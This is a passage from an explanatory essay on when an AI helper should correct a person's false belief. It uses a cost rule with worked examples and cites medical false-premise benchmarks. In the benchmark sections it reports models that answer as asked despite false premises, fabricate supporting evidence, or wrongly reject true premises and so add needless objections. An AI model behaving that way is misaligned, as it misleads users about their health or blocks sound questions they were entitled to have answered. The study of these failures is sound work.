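c + r(1 − q)(na + mL)

Correcting is better when the second cost is lower than the first. Rearranging gives

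c < rq(na + mL) + (1 − r)H

On the right side, one term is the future harm that a successful correction would prevent, and another is the harm that speaking first would prevent if the helper is wrong about the goal.

Suppose c = 5, q = 0.8, a = 1 and n = 3.

| Setting | Right side of the rule | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| The reading is certain and the helper is always there (r = 1, m = 0) | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | Act around |
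| The helper will be absent once, at a loss of 10 (r = 1, m = 1, L = 10) | 0.8 × (3 + 10) = 10.4 | Correct |
| The helper is always there but may have misread the goal (r = 0.9, m = 0, H = 40) | 0.9 × 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 40 = 6.16 | Correct |

If m is the expected number of absences, correcting the mistake becomes better than acting around it once m passes about 0.33, or roughly a one in three chance that the person will face the problem alone. In the last setting, acting around the mistake is better only if the helper is more than about 93% sure of its interpretation, so even a helper that is right most of the time can have good reason to speak first.

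Frequent small mistakes also add up. If the reading is certain and there are no absences, correcting becomes worthwhile from the seventh occasion. But this depends on q, the probability that the correction sticks. Bill might keep his theory of the thermostat even after an explanation, and if q were only 0.1, it would take more than 50 occasions to justify explaining, which he could easily reach in a single winter.

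The rule gives the same answer as Mill in the case of the collapsing bridge. A warning would come too late to work, so q is zero, and the bystander is almost certain that the man doesn't want to fall. The right side is therefore close to zero, and the bystander should act. If a false belief won't affect anything the person does, a and L are both zero, so a helper that is sure of this can stay silent.

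### Acting first and telling afterwards

The rule compares two responses, but the bystander can also combine them by seizing the man and then explaining why. A Lunar Lander helper could alter the player's commands during the descent and afterwards show a replay that marks where the player fired the engine too late. The explanation is less disruptive then because the player is no longer busy.

Suppose that correcting the person afterwards costs 1 instead of 5 and is just as likely to stick. The helper absorbs the mistake once, pays 1 to explain it, and faces the later costs only if the explanation fails. In the second setting above, the total is 1 + 1 + 0.2 × (2 + 10) = 4.4. These are the expected costs of all three responses, with the lowest in bold:

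| Setting | Only act around | Correct first | Act now, tell later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain reading, helper always there | 3 | 5.6 | **2.4** |
| Helper absent once | 13 | 7.6 | **4.4** |
| 10% chance of a misread goal | 6.7 | **5.54** | 6.26 |

Telling the person later is best in the first two settings, including the one in which the original rule favoured acting around the mistake. A lack of time to explain is therefore often a reason to postpone the explanation rather than omit it. In the third setting, the explanation comes too late to prevent the harm of serving the wrong goal.

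That harm is smaller if the person can undo the action. If Pepper puts Alice's bowl back and tells her, she can move it again. But if a robot throws away a carton of milk because it wrongly thinks she no longer wants it, explaining afterward won't get the milk back. A helper that plans to explain later should therefore choose an action the person can reverse, even if another would be slightly quicker.

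### A goal that depends on the mistake

Acting around a mistaken belief makes sense only if the person would still want the goal after learning the truth. Pollack's caller would still want to speak to Kathy after learning that she has left the hospital, so a helper can dial her home number.

*Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the goal may disappear once the false belief is corrected. A man with colorectal cancer believes he will have to wear a colostomy bag forever, and his niece or nephew asks how to manage social situations with a permanent colostomy. But surgeons can often reconnect the bowel, so he may not need a permanent bag. Even good advice that took the question literally would address a problem he may never have, and it would make the false belief look reasonable.

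In another example, a woman of 70 has advanced lymphoma, and her companions have told her that she will get no treatment. Her child asks what the family should expect. A gentle description of end-of-life care would answer the question, but advanced lymphoma is treatable and sometimes curable. If that answer leads the family to give up on treatment, the harm could be enormous. With H at 1,000 and c still at 5, even a 1% chance of having misread what the family wants justifies correcting the mistake.

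A correction can also overstate the case, because some patients do need a permanent colostomy. The relative needs to hear that it isn't inevitable and that the surgeon can say whether it is likely in this case. The social advice may still be useful after that.

### False premises in questions to chatbots

For a chatbot, literal help means answering the question as the person asked it. Doctors often address the patient's misconception and then respond to the patient's situation instead of the original question. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) calls this redirection.

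In one of the study's examples, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin has stubbed her toe, which has turned red, and asks how best to remove what she thinks is a splinter. She needs someone to examine the toe in person immediately, because infections in people with diabetes can quickly become serious. GPT-5 warned her not to remove the splinter herself if the toe was red, then explained how to remove it.

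Sambara and colleagues collected 1,103 questions from a medical forum on Reddit where a clinician had redirected the person asking, and tested five models on 100 of them. They recorded whether each reply addressed any of the question's false assumptions and whether it still gave the answer that depended on them. In a further test, they told the models what the false assumptions were.

| Model | Addressed a false assumption | Still answered as asked | Still answered as asked when told the false assumptions |
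|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 60% | 33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 72% | 80% | 49% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 74% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 74% | 39% |

At least 61 of GPT-5's 100 replies must have done both, since the two percentages add up to 161. Physicians examined ten replies that addressed a false assumption, and in three of them the correction took up no more than 5% of the text. A correction is less likely to have a lasting effect when a page of instructions for the mistaken plan follows it. Finding the mistake is only part of the problem, since the last column shows that the models often still answered the question even when the mistake had been identified exactly.

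*Cancer-Myth* is a harder test of whether models notice the mistake. The researchers used language models to write questions based on 994 common myths, kept those that had fooled one of three older models, and had cancer doctors check them, which left 585 questions. GPT-5 fully corrected the false premise in 42.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 41.4%, Claude 4 Sonnet in 40.0% and GPT-4o in 5.8%. GPT-4o was one of the models used to select the questions, so comparing its score with the newer models' scores exaggerates the progress since then. These figures don't measure how often a model misses a false premise in an ordinary conversation.

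Letting a model reason before it answers helps a little. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into requests that took the claims for granted to different degrees. With reasoning switched on, models were 2–11% more accurate overall but still failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. The failure rate rose to 37–70% when users seemed most convinced and firmly demanded an article with evidence for the claim.

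However, a person who demands such an article may not believe the claim. They could be preparing for a debate or writing a parody, in which case an assistant that argues with them has misunderstood their goal. Inventing evidence would be wrong either way. The researchers examined 240 replies in which two of the models had supported false claims. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always in response to a request for an article.

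Some newer models object much more readily to nonsense questions. BullshitBench contains 100 of them, covering software, finance, law, medicine and physics. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models accepted such questions at least half the time until the second half of 2025, when Anthropic's Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. Arena reports that the Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models did far better than any other company's, which suggests that training can change this behaviour. But nonsense is easier to recognise than a plausible medical mistake, and a test containing only bad questions can't measure how often a model objects to good ones.

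Models released since these tests may well catch more false premises, but the *MedRedFlag* results show that catching them won't be enough if the models still answer the question.

### When the helper is the one who is wrong

The simplest way to make a chatbot catch more mistakes is to tell it to look for them. Zhu and colleagues used an automatic method to write the best warning they could, and it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 41% to 88%. But accuracy on 150 questions that doctors had confirmed were sound fell from 96% to 68%, according to the online summary of *Cancer-Myth*. Adding a monitoring agent to a team of AI agents based on GPT-4o raised their score on the false premises from 2% to 81%, but lowered their accuracy on sound questions from 90% to 35%.

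Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that across several models and four sets of questions, the methods that caught the most false premises also tended to reject the most true ones. The weak point was the fact-checking step, which often rejected premises it couldn't confirm.

Most questions people ask chatbots are sound. Wang and colleagues read 100 real ones and found that only about 13 rested on a false premise. In one of their tests, Gemini 3 Flash checked single premises using web search and rejected 93.7% of the false ones and 23.7% of the true ones. If each question has one premise, then out of 100 questions it would object correctly to about 12 and wrongly to about 21, so only 37% of its objections would be right.

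On the cancer questions, the model rejected 96% of the false premises and 69% of the true ones, so only about 17% of its objections would be right. The share is low partly because the questions with true premises in this set are ones that other models had already wrongly flagged. Wang and colleagues also point out that false premises may be more common in medical questions than in questions generally.

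Plain answering without any special check did best when the scores for both kinds of question were combined in realistic proportions. But the combined score treats a needless objection as at least as serious as a missed mistake. If 37% of a helper's objections are right, objecting is worthwhile when a missed mistake does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a needless objection. If only 17% are right, a missed mistake has to do about 5 times as much harm. Missing a wrong date in a history question might not do enough harm to meet either threshold, but missing a family's belief that lymphoma is untreatable would meet both.

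Checking premises doesn't always make answers worse overall. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of a medical language model, tested a prompt with instructions to look for mistaken premises that matter and to ask questions when important information is missing. All four models tested scored higher with the prompt on HealthBench Professional, a set of medical tasks, and longer answers did not account for the improvement. The prompt covers only errors with consequences, which may help explain why the results differ from those of the cancer tests. It also instructs the model to flag problems separately from the requested work. This seems sensible for a translation or a summary, but it could lead to the kind of reply that the woman with the red toe received.

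A helper that may be wrong can also phrase its correction as a question. Asking "Has your surgeon said the bag will be permanent?" does little harm if the premise is true, and it lets the family find the mistake if it isn't. Acting silently gives the person no chance to object. If a robot wrongly believes that Alice's bowl has moved and "returns" another one to the cabinet, she may never learn why there are now two bowls there. The rule above doesn't properly cover helpers that may be wrong, because it assumes that a mistaken correction does no harm beyond c. A confident false correction can leave someone who was right with a new false belief, and the helper should count that harm too.

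### What the rule leaves out

Some people want to know whenever they are wrong, even when the correction takes more time or effort than it saves. A trainee pilot might want to hear about every command the helper altered, while someone who uses a robot arm to eat might prefer it to fix small errors without comment. The rule could conflict with either preference. A helper should treat a standing preference like this as an instruction, not weigh it against other considerations. It can ask about these preferences once, before the task starts, when a question causes almost no disruption. But people can't agree in advance to kinds of help they haven't imagined.

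The rule also counts only the person's own losses. If Alice wrongly thinks the spare key is under the mat, she may tell a guest, who then gets stuck outside. And the rule treats each unassisted loss as separate, though the first might teach the person the truth. Someone who pours a drink from the wrong bottle will probably read the label next time, so multiplying L by m can overstate the harm of leaving a mistake alone. It can also understate the harm if the first loss is fatal.

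The helper's developer chooses the numbers, and may have reasons to choose them badly. A company that worries about annoying its users could set the penalty for correcting them too high. It could also assume that its product will always be available, which makes m zero and favours silent help. Its users would then learn less and depend on the product more.

Finally, the rule assumes that the helper's estimate of the loss is right. When the bridge is merely dangerous, Mill leaves the man to judge whether to cross, because only he knows how much he wants to. A helper could multiply the chance of a fall by the harm of drowning, conclude that the man should not cross, and turn back everyone, including the doctor.
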